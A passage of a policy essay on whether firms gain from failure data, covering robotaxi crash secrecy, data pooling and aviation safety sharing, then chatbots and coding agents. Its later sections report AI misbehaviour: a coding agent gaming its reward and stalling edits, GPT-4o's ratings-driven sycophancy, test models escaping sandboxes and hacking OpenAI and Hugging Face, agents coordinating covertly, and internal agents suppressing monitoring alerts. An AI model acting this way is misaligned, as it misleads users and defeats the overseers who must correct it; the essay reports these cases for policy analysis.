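The last row allows for a second effect of secrecy. Later victims may find it harder to prove that a crash was part of a pattern, so the firm pays them less. The firm also keeps the first year's recordings, but it neglects the redesign even if those recordings are worthless as training data.

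Secrecy can hurt the firm as well. Customers who know that firms settle in secret may suspect every product and buy less, even from firms whose products are safe. Daughety and Reinganum find that a firm may then prefer to commit to openness if it can cheaply prove that it is keeping that commitment. A robotaxi company could prove this by letting an outside auditor compare its settlements with its public crash reports.

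The model fits customers better than bystanders. A pedestrian cannot avoid a company by reading about its settlements, though regulators and journalists can act on what they read. The crash reporting order also limits what a settlement can hide, because a company has to report a serious crash even if the victim agrees to keep quiet. But if the company withholds the narrative from the public and pays the victim for silence, the public may see neither side's account of what went wrong.

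### What insurers cannot see

Insurers could charge a careless company higher premiums before it has a crash, but they say they lack the data to do so. Washington reported in July that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) wants credible figures on how often automated cars crash, how severe the crashes are, what causes them and what repairs cost. Without those figures, an insurer cannot price automated miles differently from miles driven by humans. NAMIC also says that no clear legal framework establishes who owns the cars' data or who may see it after an accident.

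Another trade group, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, wants insurers to be able to identify the driving system and software in each vehicle. APCIA (2026) calls this information essential for underwriting. Companies may keep a similar item out of public crash reports. The group has pressed Congress on the point and, according to the repair trade magazine Paint & Panel, opposed a self-driving bill as drafted, partly because insurers need access to vehicle data.

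Insurers have commercial reasons for wanting the data, such as improving their chances in disputes over who pays, but their lack of it also matters for safety. If an insurer does not know which cars are running a riskier new software release, it will raise the premium only after enough claims have come in, and by then the company may have replaced the release.

### Testing behaviour instead of counting crashes

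NHTSA is working on a more direct approach. In July its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It will first seek public and industry comments, and it aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The effort follows Waymo's failures around school buses and construction zones, and cases of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

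Such tests could reveal a lack of care before anyone is hurt. If every car had to stop for a school bus in a standard set of situations, a regulator would not need to infer from scattered reports whether a company had taken the problem seriously. But a company can train its software for a known test, and the test would miss failures that nobody has thought of yet. NHTSA would have to keep adding new failures to the tests, so it would need companies to disclose them.

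Outsiders would also need access to the results. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. In September, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about how it had certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered but marked the whole file confidential, and that the public version is a single sentence saying so. Riders, insurers and independent researchers therefore can't judge the answers, though NHTSA still can.

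## Whether shared incident data would change the incentive

A crash report filed with a regulator helps outsiders judge a company, but it rarely contains enough for a rival to prevent the same crash. Some researchers want companies to share the recordings themselves, or at least the lessons in them. Data pooling, in which several firms learn from a common stock of data, could weaken any perverse incentive, because a firm would gain less from its own crashes and everyone together would gain more.

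### What pooling does to the stakes

In the care model, pooling lowers *V*, the firm's gain from its own crash data, and raises *W*, everyone's gain. *V* falls partly because the firm can't use a lesson to win customers from rivals who have learned it too. The firm is also more likely to learn the same lesson from another firm's crash, so its own crash adds less.

In the earlier example, a crash does $5 million of harm, and the firm pays for 60% of it and loses another $1 million in reputation and permits. Suppose pooling cuts *V* from $0.5 million to $0.1 million and raises *W* from $0.5 million to $2 million. If that $2 million is all harm avoided, the data from every five shared crashes prevents two similar ones.

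| | *V* | *W* | Firm's stake | Society's stake | Crashes relative to the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data | $0.5m | $0.5m | $3.5m | $4.5m | 29% above |
| Pooled data | $0.1m | $2.0m | $3.9m | $3.0m | 23% below |

With pooling, the firm becomes more cautious than is optimal, but its own behaviour changes less than the last column suggests. Its stake rises from $3.5 million to $3.9 million, which reduces its crashes by only about 10%. Most of the change in that column comes from the optimal crash rate, which rises by half because a crash that prevents others is a smaller loss to society. The main benefit of pooling is therefore the crashes that other firms avoid.

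Too much caution can also keep a useful service off the road. In the district where the service was worth $140,000 a year, the firm with separate data entered and society lost $10,200. With pooled data, the firm's total cost rises to about $142,200, so it stays out. The service would have cost society only about $131,800, so society misses a gain of $8,200. This matters less if the lessons spread slowly. If *W* rose only to $1 million, crashes would be about 3% above the best rate.

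### What companies fear to reveal

The best evidence on why companies don't share data comes from Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Six worked in the traditional car industry and six, including a university professor, in specialised self-driving technology.

The interviewees all thought sharing would be useful. One described the self-driving cars around San Francisco Bay that "just collect the same data over and over". They did not consider privacy a serious obstacle, since most of their companies already blurred faces. They worried instead about what the data would reveal about the company:

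- **How it defines safety.** The times and places where a company collects data show which situations it considers dangerous.
- **How it builds its machine learning.** The format and labels can expose internal tools, sensor designs and prototypes that are not yet on sale.
- **Where its cars fail.** A dataset that engineers assembled to correct a weakness points to that weakness.
- **Who may be liable.** Many rare events involve drivers who broke the law, and drivers who fear exposure may stop letting the company collect data.

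Interviewees also saw safety data as a competitive edge, largely because dangerous scenes are so expensive to find and label. One interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people labelling data. Another interviewee said that whoever develops the solutions first is "the first to go to market". Many believed their own company led in some part of this work, but one was sceptical and said, "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage." Those who believed this could all be right if each company leads in a different part, and each would then have something to learn from the others.

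Sandhaus and colleagues' twelve interviews can identify reasons for secrecy but not how common each one is. They found participants through their own professional networks, so the sample probably leans towards people comfortable discussing their work, and it covers only Western companies. The interviewees described what they believed their companies would lose by sharing data, but nobody has measured those losses. Some interviewees, such as a researcher who modelled driver distraction, may have known little about commercial strategy.

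### When rivals would agree to pool

Companies might refuse to pool incident data even if no secrets leaked. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models two identical firms whose machines become more productive as the firms learn from using them. Each firm chooses how many machines to deploy in a first period and can add more in a second. If the firms pool their data, each learns from both firms' first-period machines instead of only its own.

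If the price of the product is fixed, pooling data always raises the firms' combined profit, which is Tong and Manea's measure of welfare. With pooled data, a firm could leave its plans unchanged and still get more productive machines.

Pooling does not always lead to more early deployment, however. An extra early car later benefits a firm by providing rides and by supplying data that improves the rest of the fleet. Pooling increases the rides the car provides, because every car works better, but it reduces the improvement from the car's data, because the rival's data has already provided part of it. In an invented example, each firm has 1,000 cars and will not add any in the second period. The table shows how many daily rides one more early car adds later.

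| | Rides by the extra car | Extra rides by the firm's other cars | Total for the firm | Total including the rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data | 10 | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Pooled, and learning slows sharply | 11 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 12 |
| Pooled, and learning stays fast | 12.5 | 2 | 14.5 | 16.5 |

If learning slows sharply, sharing data makes an early car worth less to the firm, so the firm deploys fewer cars. If learning stays fast, the firm deploys more. In both cases it ignores the rival's gain, so it deploys fewer cars than would be best for the two firms together.

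Competition can lead firms to refuse to pool incident data at all, because more productive fleets supply more rides, which lowers the price. Suppose pooling lets each fleet provide 12,000 rides a day instead of 10,000, the price starts at $20, and costs don't change. Each firm would then earn less by pooling if the price fell below about $16.67.

| Price drop for each extra 1,000 rides | Price after pooling | Combined revenue before | Combined revenue after | Do the firms pool? |
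|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $18 | $400,000 | $432,000 | Yes |
| $1.00 | $16 | $400,000 | $384,000 | No |

Tong and Manea conclude that governments should not require every industry to share data, because the effect depends on how strongly demand responds to price. But they compare only what firms earn. In the second row, riders would gain $88,000 a day from cheaper and more plentiful rides, while the firms would lose $16,000, so requiring the firms to pool their data would still do more good than harm.

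Falling prices are probably not the main reason robotaxi companies keep their data to themselves, because these companies still provide a small share of all rides and can draw customers from human drivers with slightly lower fares. In Tong and Manea's simulations, pooling data stays profitable in markets like this even as more firms enter.

The model helps explain whether firms would join a pool, but not whether the pool would make them safer, because it leaves out accidents, damages and the firms' choice of how careful to be.

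### What airlines share

American aviation is the usual model for sharing safety data. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report hazards and their own mistakes, and it removes the names from their reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, so the system mostly collects near misses.

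Airlines also pool flight data. In 2007 the FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, according to *Safety Data Sharing*, a guide from the business aviation trade group NBAA. ASIAS combines the airlines' own safety data with public and FAA data. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, analyses the data, and members see findings that do not identify any airline.

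ASIAS's *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing* traces the effort back to two crashes in 1996 that killed 340 people. A White House commission then called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within a decade, and in 1997 the government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

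Pooled flight data cannot explain much of that fall, because ASIAS began only near the end of it. For most of the decade, CAST studied past accidents, and it moved towards incident data later, according to a summary of aviation's lessons published by NHTSA (2016). The manager of ASIAS at MITRE credits CAST with the whole 83%, but FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* also credits new aircraft, regulations and other work. Nobody can separate these causes, because there was no comparable group of airlines outside the effort. The record is therefore better evidence for studying crashes thoroughly and spreading the lessons than for pooling near misses. Fatal airline crashes have since become so rare that any further benefit from ASIAS would be hard to detect.

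Airlines also have less to lose by sharing than self-driving companies do. They buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, and a lesson about a cockpit procedure wins an airline few passengers from its rivals. A self-driving company competes on the skill that the data would improve. American aviation also relies on oversight as well as goodwill. FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, and they can follow up if it hasn't.

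### What carmakers share

The car industry's Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is based on the aviation model. NHTSA and MITRE convened it in 2018, according to MITRE (2025). NHTSA reports that thirteen carmakers, including Tesla, have contributed data, and that the participants account for about 90% of new vehicles sold in the United States. Waymo is not a participant.

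The carmakers tell MITRE which safety features each vehicle has, and MITRE matches this with police crash records. MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2024) explains that the government sees only combined results, never an individual company's data. Each carmaker can compare its own vehicles with the average.

In 2022, PARTS found that vehicles with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as those without them (PARTS's *Largest Government-Automaker Study Shows Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking Reduce*). This is evidence that the features work, but it does not show that sharing data reduced accidents, because the carmakers had already installed the features. A later study recorded whether a vehicle left the factory with a feature, but not whether the feature was on when the vehicle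 crashed (MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*).

PARTS could still prevent accidents if a carmaker discovers that its braking is worse than average and improves it. But the carmakers do not exchange recordings that a rival could use to train a driving model, and MITRE described data taken directly from vehicles as a longer-term aim. PARTS shows that competitors will trust an intermediary with some information, but not yet with the kind the interviewees wanted to protect.

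Comparisons between companies would affect care more if insurers could see them. *Data and Incentives* (Liang and Madsen, 2020) studies a similar problem, in which a lender or insurer judges people partly by the records of others. People make more effort when the comparison group faced the same circumstances, because the comparison removes luck, but less when the group shares the same underlying quality, because their own record then reveals less. An insurer could compare two robotaxi fleets in the same snowstorm and charge the more careful one less. But if both companies licensed the same driving software, each company's own record would count for less.

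### Britain's no-blame investigations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government investigate incidents and share what it learns. The transport secretary can appoint inspectors to understand and reduce the risks of self-driving vehicles, not to establish blame or liability. Britain already investigates air, rail and marine accidents in this way. A company's rivals would learn why its vehicle crashed, but they would not receive its training data and would have to develop their own fix.

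Someone can still be held responsible for a crash after a no-blame investigation. The Act also penalizes companies that break the rules, and it makes withholding important safety information a crime in some cases. Under an earlier law, passed in 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim when the car causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim does not have to wait for anyone to prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

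There is no evidence yet on whether the British scheme reduces accidents. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The case for the scheme rests on the record of aviation investigations, where inspectors can study the wreckage of an aircraft type that many airlines fly. A finding about one company's driving software may be less useful to a company that built its software differently.

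### Sharing the lesson without the recording

Much of what companies want to keep secret is in the footage and labels, and rivals may not need either if they have a test scenario, which describes a dangerous situation so that other companies can recreate it in their own simulators. In *Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025), Sandhaus suggests that companies turn such situations into "exam questions" that every self-driving car must pass. One question might have pedestrians coming from one side and vehicles from the other. Qian Yang, a co-author of the interview study, proposes that a federal agency build a virtual city for these tests and encourage companies to add to it.

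A scenario can also be more useful than a recording. Recordings from one company's cameras and lidar may not suit a rival's sensors, but any company can simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Yang expects companies to offer tests that their own cars probably already pass, which gives them a reason to take part but also a reason to leave out failures they have not fixed. Other companies' cars may have the same failures. A regulator could instead require companies to submit a scenario by a set deadline after every serious failure, whether or not they have a fix.

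Federated learning is another way to protect the recordings. Each company trains a common model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, which a coordinator combines. An interviewee whose company was developing the method told Sandhaus and colleagues that similar approaches had improved medical algorithms by 30 to 40%, but that is one person's figure from a different field. Self-driving companies would first have to agree on a common model even though their sensors and software differ. They would also need extra safeguards, because researchers have shown that the changes to a model can sometimes reveal the training examples that produced them.

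Federated learning protects trade secrets by hiding a company's data from rivals, but the rivals still benefit from the data. A company that guards its recordings in order to reach the market first therefore has almost as much reason to refuse federated learning as to refuse to share the recordings themselves.

Universities could act as intermediaries, taking limited data from companies and publishing what is safe to share. Several interviewees were more open to this than to sharing with rivals, because it would help their companies' reputations and expose less. Sandhaus and colleagues want universities to refuse any agreement that prevents adequate data from being published. That may be hard for a researcher whose next project depends on the same company, so an intermediary with public funding would find it easier to refuse.

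### Making every developer share

A voluntary pool encourages free riding, in which a firm uses what others contribute and adds little itself. Suppose a lesson would be worth $200,000 to each of ten firms, but analysing the crash costs $300,000. The ten together would gain $1.7 million from the analysis, yet any firm that paid for it alone would lose $100,000. They could solve this by each paying $30,000 to a shared team of analysts.

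Pooling is harder to arrange when firms differ in size. If a large company learns nine new lessons a year and a start-up learns one, pooling gives the start-up nine lessons and the large company only one. The large company therefore has the least reason to join, even though its data would help the most. The pool could pay firms for what they contribute, or limit each firm's access in proportion to its contribution.

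A law that required every developer to share crash data would prevent the largest firms from opting out. Limiting the law to crashes might create the best incentives. A firm would then gain less from a crash but keep the full value of its near-miss data, so it would still have a reason to collect and study it. But rivals would not see that data, which often contains the same lessons as crash data.

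Companies might respond to a sharing law by recording less. Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, points out that manufacturers can limit how much potentially incriminating data they store, and cites a report that Hyundai kept only what it considered "essential". The law would therefore have to specify what the cars must record.

Fodouop proposes that NHTSA itself learn from crashes. After each crash, the company would send the agency enough data to reconstruct it, perhaps covering the minute before impact. NHTSA would replay the crash in its own simulator, test what would have prevented it, such as braking one second earlier, and then decide whether to change the safety standard for every manufacturer. For example, if a car failed to see a pedestrian whose grey clothes matched the road, NHTSA could require all self-driving cars to detect such pedestrians from a set distance.

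This would spread a lesson even to companies that did not want it. Fodouop argues that NHTSA already has the power to collect the data, but that Congress would have to provide money and exempt the agency from parts of the normal rule-making process, which is too slow for updates after individual crashes. After its recent staff losses, NHTSA would also need many more engineers. Some driving systems are single large models whose decisions even their designers struggle to explain, so NHTSA could test whether such a car brakes in time but might not find out why it had failed.

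Fodouop expects this kind of regulation to control crash risks better than lawsuits and to make trials unnecessary. But if companies also stopped paying victims, they would have little reason other than the rules to prevent crashes. In the pooled example, a firm that paid no damages would have a stake of only $0.9 million and more than three times the best number of crashes, unless the rules prevented them. The plan is safer as an addition to liability than as a replacement.

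Two bills in Congress would help the government judge self-driving car companies, but neither would give a rival enough detail to learn how to prevent a particular crash. The AV Safety Data Act, a House bill, would extend federal reporting to data such as miles driven and unplanned stops. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require developers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their cars are safe enough.

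### Cooperation that reduces competition

Companies that meet to discuss safety can also agree not to compete on it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of delaying pollution-control equipment through an agreement to share patents on it. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel engines. Self-driving companies could similarly agree on a level of safety that suited all of them.

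These cases do not make every exchange of safety data illegal. American courts generally weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, and an independent intermediary can keep prices, expansion plans and release dates out of the shared data. It also helps if companies share only descriptions of what went wrong, so that they can still compete to solve the problem. Each would have less reason to look for a better solution if it had to give that solution away.

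### Using the data in court

A company may refuse to share a recording because a victim's lawyer could use it. Congress could encourage sharing by keeping pooled data out of court, but this might undo the gain in safety. Suppose such protection lowered the share of harm the firm pays for from 60% to 40%. With pooled data, its stake would be $2.9 million, down from $3.5 million before sharing, and it would have about 21% more crashes than before. In this example, pooling makes the firm more careful only if it still pays for more than 52% of the harm.

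Under American aviation law, lawyers suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, but they can use facts that its investigators gather. A data pool could follow the same principle, protecting the analysis a company contributes while leaving victims free to demand the original recording of an accident. Contributing would then add little to the company's legal risk, since a court could already order it to hand over the recording.

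People hurt in a crash can get the recording from the company only if the company still has it and admits that it does. For years after the Key Largo crash, Tesla did not admit it had the recording. If an independent pool kept its own copy and released it to the people hurt, they would not have to rely on the company to find it. Companies would probably not join such a pool voluntarily, because it would make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

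## Whether the incentive exists for chatbots and software agents

A self-driving company has few serious crashes, and it can lose its permit over a single one. A company that runs a chatbot or a coding assistant has failures every minute and loses almost nothing from most of them. The user deletes the bad code, or acts on a wrong answer and never finds out it was wrong. If *V*, the private value of the data from one failure, distorts a firm's behaviour anywhere, it should do so here, because the firm loses so little from each failure.

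### How use becomes training data

The large developers train on what consumers type. OpenAI may use ChatGPT conversations and tasks given to Codex, its coding agent, unless the user opts out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Google uses Gemini app data to improve its generative models, and human reviewers look at some of it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains on consumer chats if the user allows it (*Is my data used for model training?*). Anthropic said when it changed its terms that it keeps those chats for five years instead of 30 days.

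Some of these rules let companies train on failures in particular. When a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safeguards team works with. A flagged conversation is probably a chatbot company's closest equivalent to a crash recording. But OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, so it may learn least from the uses where mistakes are most expensive.

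Coding tools get a clearer signal, because a programmer either keeps a suggestion or doesn't. On 24 April 2026 GitHub began training on individual users' interactions with its Copilot assistant unless they opt out, a change it announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The data includes suggestions users accept or modify. GitHub had already trained on interactions by Microsoft's employees, after which users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages.

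Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published more detail. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company turns the responses into a reward. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *z*, showing a suggestion earns on average

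*0.75z − 0.25(1 − z) = z − 0.25*

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and nearly all those that disappeared were ones they would have rejected.

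This method needs fresh mistakes because it learns from the current model's own behaviour, so Cursor has to put each new version in front of users and see what they reject. But a rejected suggestion distracts a programmer only briefly, so, like a scrape with a bollard, it can leave everyone better off.

In March 2026 Cursor described doing the same with Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. The company can release a retrained version every five hours, after checking that it does no worse on standard tests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest for billions of words of data, which suggests that a single failure improves the agent very little.

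Jackson and colleagues also explain that Cursor wants real users because it can simulate a programmer's computer fairly easily, but not the programmer. Near misses and simulation can replace most crashes as training data for a self-driving company. A coding company has good substitutes for failures that a computer can check, such as a program that doesn't run, but poorer ones for failures that depend on what the user wanted.

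Training on users can itself cause failures. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing one whenever it was likely to fail the task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later the model began asking questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and Cursor had to change the reward again.

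A user's approval also doesn't measure harm to anyone else. If a programmer accepts code with a security hole, the training software records a success, and the people whose data leaks a year later have no way to give feedback.

### A fault that users liked

The best-known case of ratings making a product worse is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several causes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check.

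Before OpenAI released the update, a few of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and its researchers had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But its release process had no test for sycophancy, the standard test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

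OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, so the failure in the field did improve later releases. But OpenAI did not need the failure to learn this, because the testers' doubts could have led it to write the same tests a week earlier.

Unlike a car crash, the flattery pleased many of the people it affected. When users like a fault, *R*, the loss of reputation and permits, can be negative at first because satisfied users come back. A firm that followed its ratings would then gain from the failure even if the data were worthless. This perverse incentive is more serious than the one crash data creates. OpenAI gave up that gain within days. It may have expected the flattery to drive users away eventually, or its staff may not have wanted to sell such a product.

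### Failures that nobody pays for

Before chatbots became popular, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the usual reasons to make a safe product seemed weaker in AI than in other industries, because customers can't judge safety, outsiders bear some of the harm, and testing takes time when companies are racing to be first. These reasons also apply to self-driving cars. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider a worst case, since the people who run companies usually care about more than that.

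An invented example shows how much the data adds to this problem. Suppose a chatbot error does the user $20 of harm on average, and the company pays none of it. If the user notices the error, the company loses 50 cents in cancelled subscriptions. If the company finds out about the error in any way, it learns something worth one cent.

| Who notices the error | Share of errors | *R* | *V* | Company's stake |
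|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only the company | 10% | $0 | $0.01 | −$0.01 |
| The user, who complains | 10% | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.49 |

The company gains from the errors in the second row, which are the chatbot equivalent of a robotaxi delaying an ambulance without the patient's family finding out. But errors that nobody notices have no value as data, and they are probably the most common kind for a chatbot.

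On average, the company's stake in avoiding an error is 4.8 cents, compared with about $20 for society. Under the formula used for cars, the accident rate is inversely proportional to the stake. If the best rate were one such error in 100,000 conversations, this company would allow about one in 240. If the data were worth nothing, the company would allow one in 250. So the data raises the number of errors by about 4%, while the harm the company never pays for raises it 400-fold. The exact figures depend on invented numbers, but *V* would have to be far larger than a cent to matter as much as the missing liability.

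### The case for releasing gradually

OpenAI has long defended releasing its systems in stages and learning from what happens. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI wrote that "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". For example, the company did not realise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice until they had been using it for some time. OpenAI has also argued, since at least 2023, that gradual release gives society time to adjust to AI.

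Critics such as O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, accept that no test before release will find every danger, because users combine a model with other software in ways its developer did not foresee and some harms take a long time to appear. They therefore want developers to be able to restrict or withdraw a model quickly. They also note that a company might hesitate because doing so could damage its reputation, lose it money, cause legal trouble, or let a less careful rival overtake it.

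The main objection is that some harms cannot be undone. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in a day because it controlled every copy. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer that lets people download its model cannot do this. Askell and colleagues wrote earlier that developing AI responsibly generally means keeping the risk of irreversible catastrophe very low, whatever its cause.

Goeschl and Pfrommer's argument for early use depends on people being able to stop once they learn that a technology is harmful. If they can't stop, learning about the harm is much less useful. The argument therefore supports gradually releasing a tool that sometimes flatters people or writes bad code, but it is a poor reason to release a model that might help somebody start an epidemic.

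Waiting for better tests is also only a partial answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. It also finds that testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested. A company then learns relatively more from real use, but knows less about what it is releasing.

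### The break-ins of 2026

A model can harm outsiders before its release, much as a test car can hit a pedestrian. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got out of the isolated systems meant to contain them, broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release.

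The models were searching for answers to the test. Hugging Face found that they had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They also got into systems belonging to users of other services. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

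Training had probably made the behaviour more likely. During an earlier training run, agents increasingly tried to get around the limits of their environment, and some received a high reward for it. One agent, assigned to recreate a piece of software, got hold of the original, copied it and received full credit. The training process rewarded this failure as a success, as it had rewarded the flattery users liked. A self-driving company seldom has this problem, because its engineers can usually tell when a car has hit something.

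OpenAI reports learning from the break-in that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. OpenAI also learned that agents took on goals from other agents and communicated when they were supposed to work alone. Investigators used the findings to make OpenAI's monitoring software catch more behaviour of this kind. OpenAI also sped up its alignment training, which aims to make models act as their developers intend, though it may not have used the recordings for this.

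OpenAI could have learned most of this sooner, from near misses before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about related activity, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses in early July and resumed testing. The company has acknowledged that some of these near misses could have led it to respond earlier. Like NASA with the foam that fell from Atlantis, OpenAI had much of the information and did not act on it. That lowers *V* for the break-in and points to poor communication inside the company rather than a desire for incidents.

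### What the break-ins cost OpenAI

OpenAI locked away the research model most responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. It also postponed the release of Astra, its next major model, though partly because of Astra's own abilities. It now uses much more computing power for monitoring. The delays probably hurt OpenAI most, because a few weeks' lead matters in this business.

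They are evidence that developers don't welcome such incidents. But unlike Cruise after its suspension, OpenAI kept its products available throughout, so it continued to earn money and learn from its users.

OpenAI faced legal costs after the Hugging Face hack. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and California sued it on 16 November. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and endangered people by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

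California wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted a million misled users, they would total $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profit from the practices and to change them under court order, which could cost more than the penalties.

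The complaint alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of those 80 or more incidents public. Disclosure is one of the three decisions that the value of failure data could affect, and secrecy lowers *R* here as it does for cars. If only a third of incidents become public, the average *R* is much lower than the Hugging Face case suggests. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give the state details that would have let others analyse the incidents and prevent them. These are allegations, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. OpenAI points to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published.

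The fixes may also be incomplete. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and turned monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If that continues, companies will miss more failures and be unable to learn from them.

### Competition among firms that use the same model

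Most businesses that offer a chatbot rent the model from a developer. If the chatbot fails, the business loses customers, but the developer may lose nothing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a theoretical study, examines who pays for safety in this arrangement. It uses the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

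In the model, a firm's cost of serving a customer is

*a + b/N<sup>β</sup>*

where *N* is the amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, *b* is how much accidents cost the firm, and *β* is how quickly more data reduces them. The developer buys some of this data, which helps every firm, and each firm can add its own.

Competition leads the firms to buy more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and wins customers from its rivals, and the firm ignores what the rivals lose. The table applies Tsoy's formulas on the assumption that the firms add some data of their own. It uses illustrative values of 0.8 for product similarity (on a scale from 0 to 1, so the products are fairly similar) and 1 for *β*.

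| Competing firms | Safety data compared with the best level for industry profit | Compared with the best level for profit and customers together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% above | 6% below |
| 5 | 91% above | 9% above |
| 10 | 165% above | 17% above |

With ten firms sharing the market, each earns less from a safer product and ends up with about 38% less safety data than it would with one rival. The percentages rise because the benchmarks fall even faster, so they don't show that more competition makes chatbots safer. The last column also leaves out any direct harm that accidents do to customers, so 17% above that benchmark could still be far too little safety data.

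The developer tends to spend too little on safety because it gains from a safer model only through the fees it negotiates with firms. If it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, and its data is only moderately useful for the firms' own tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in the economic model), it buys a quarter of the optimal amount of safety data. A minimum safety standard for the developer can correct this, but one that is too strict could drive it out of the market.

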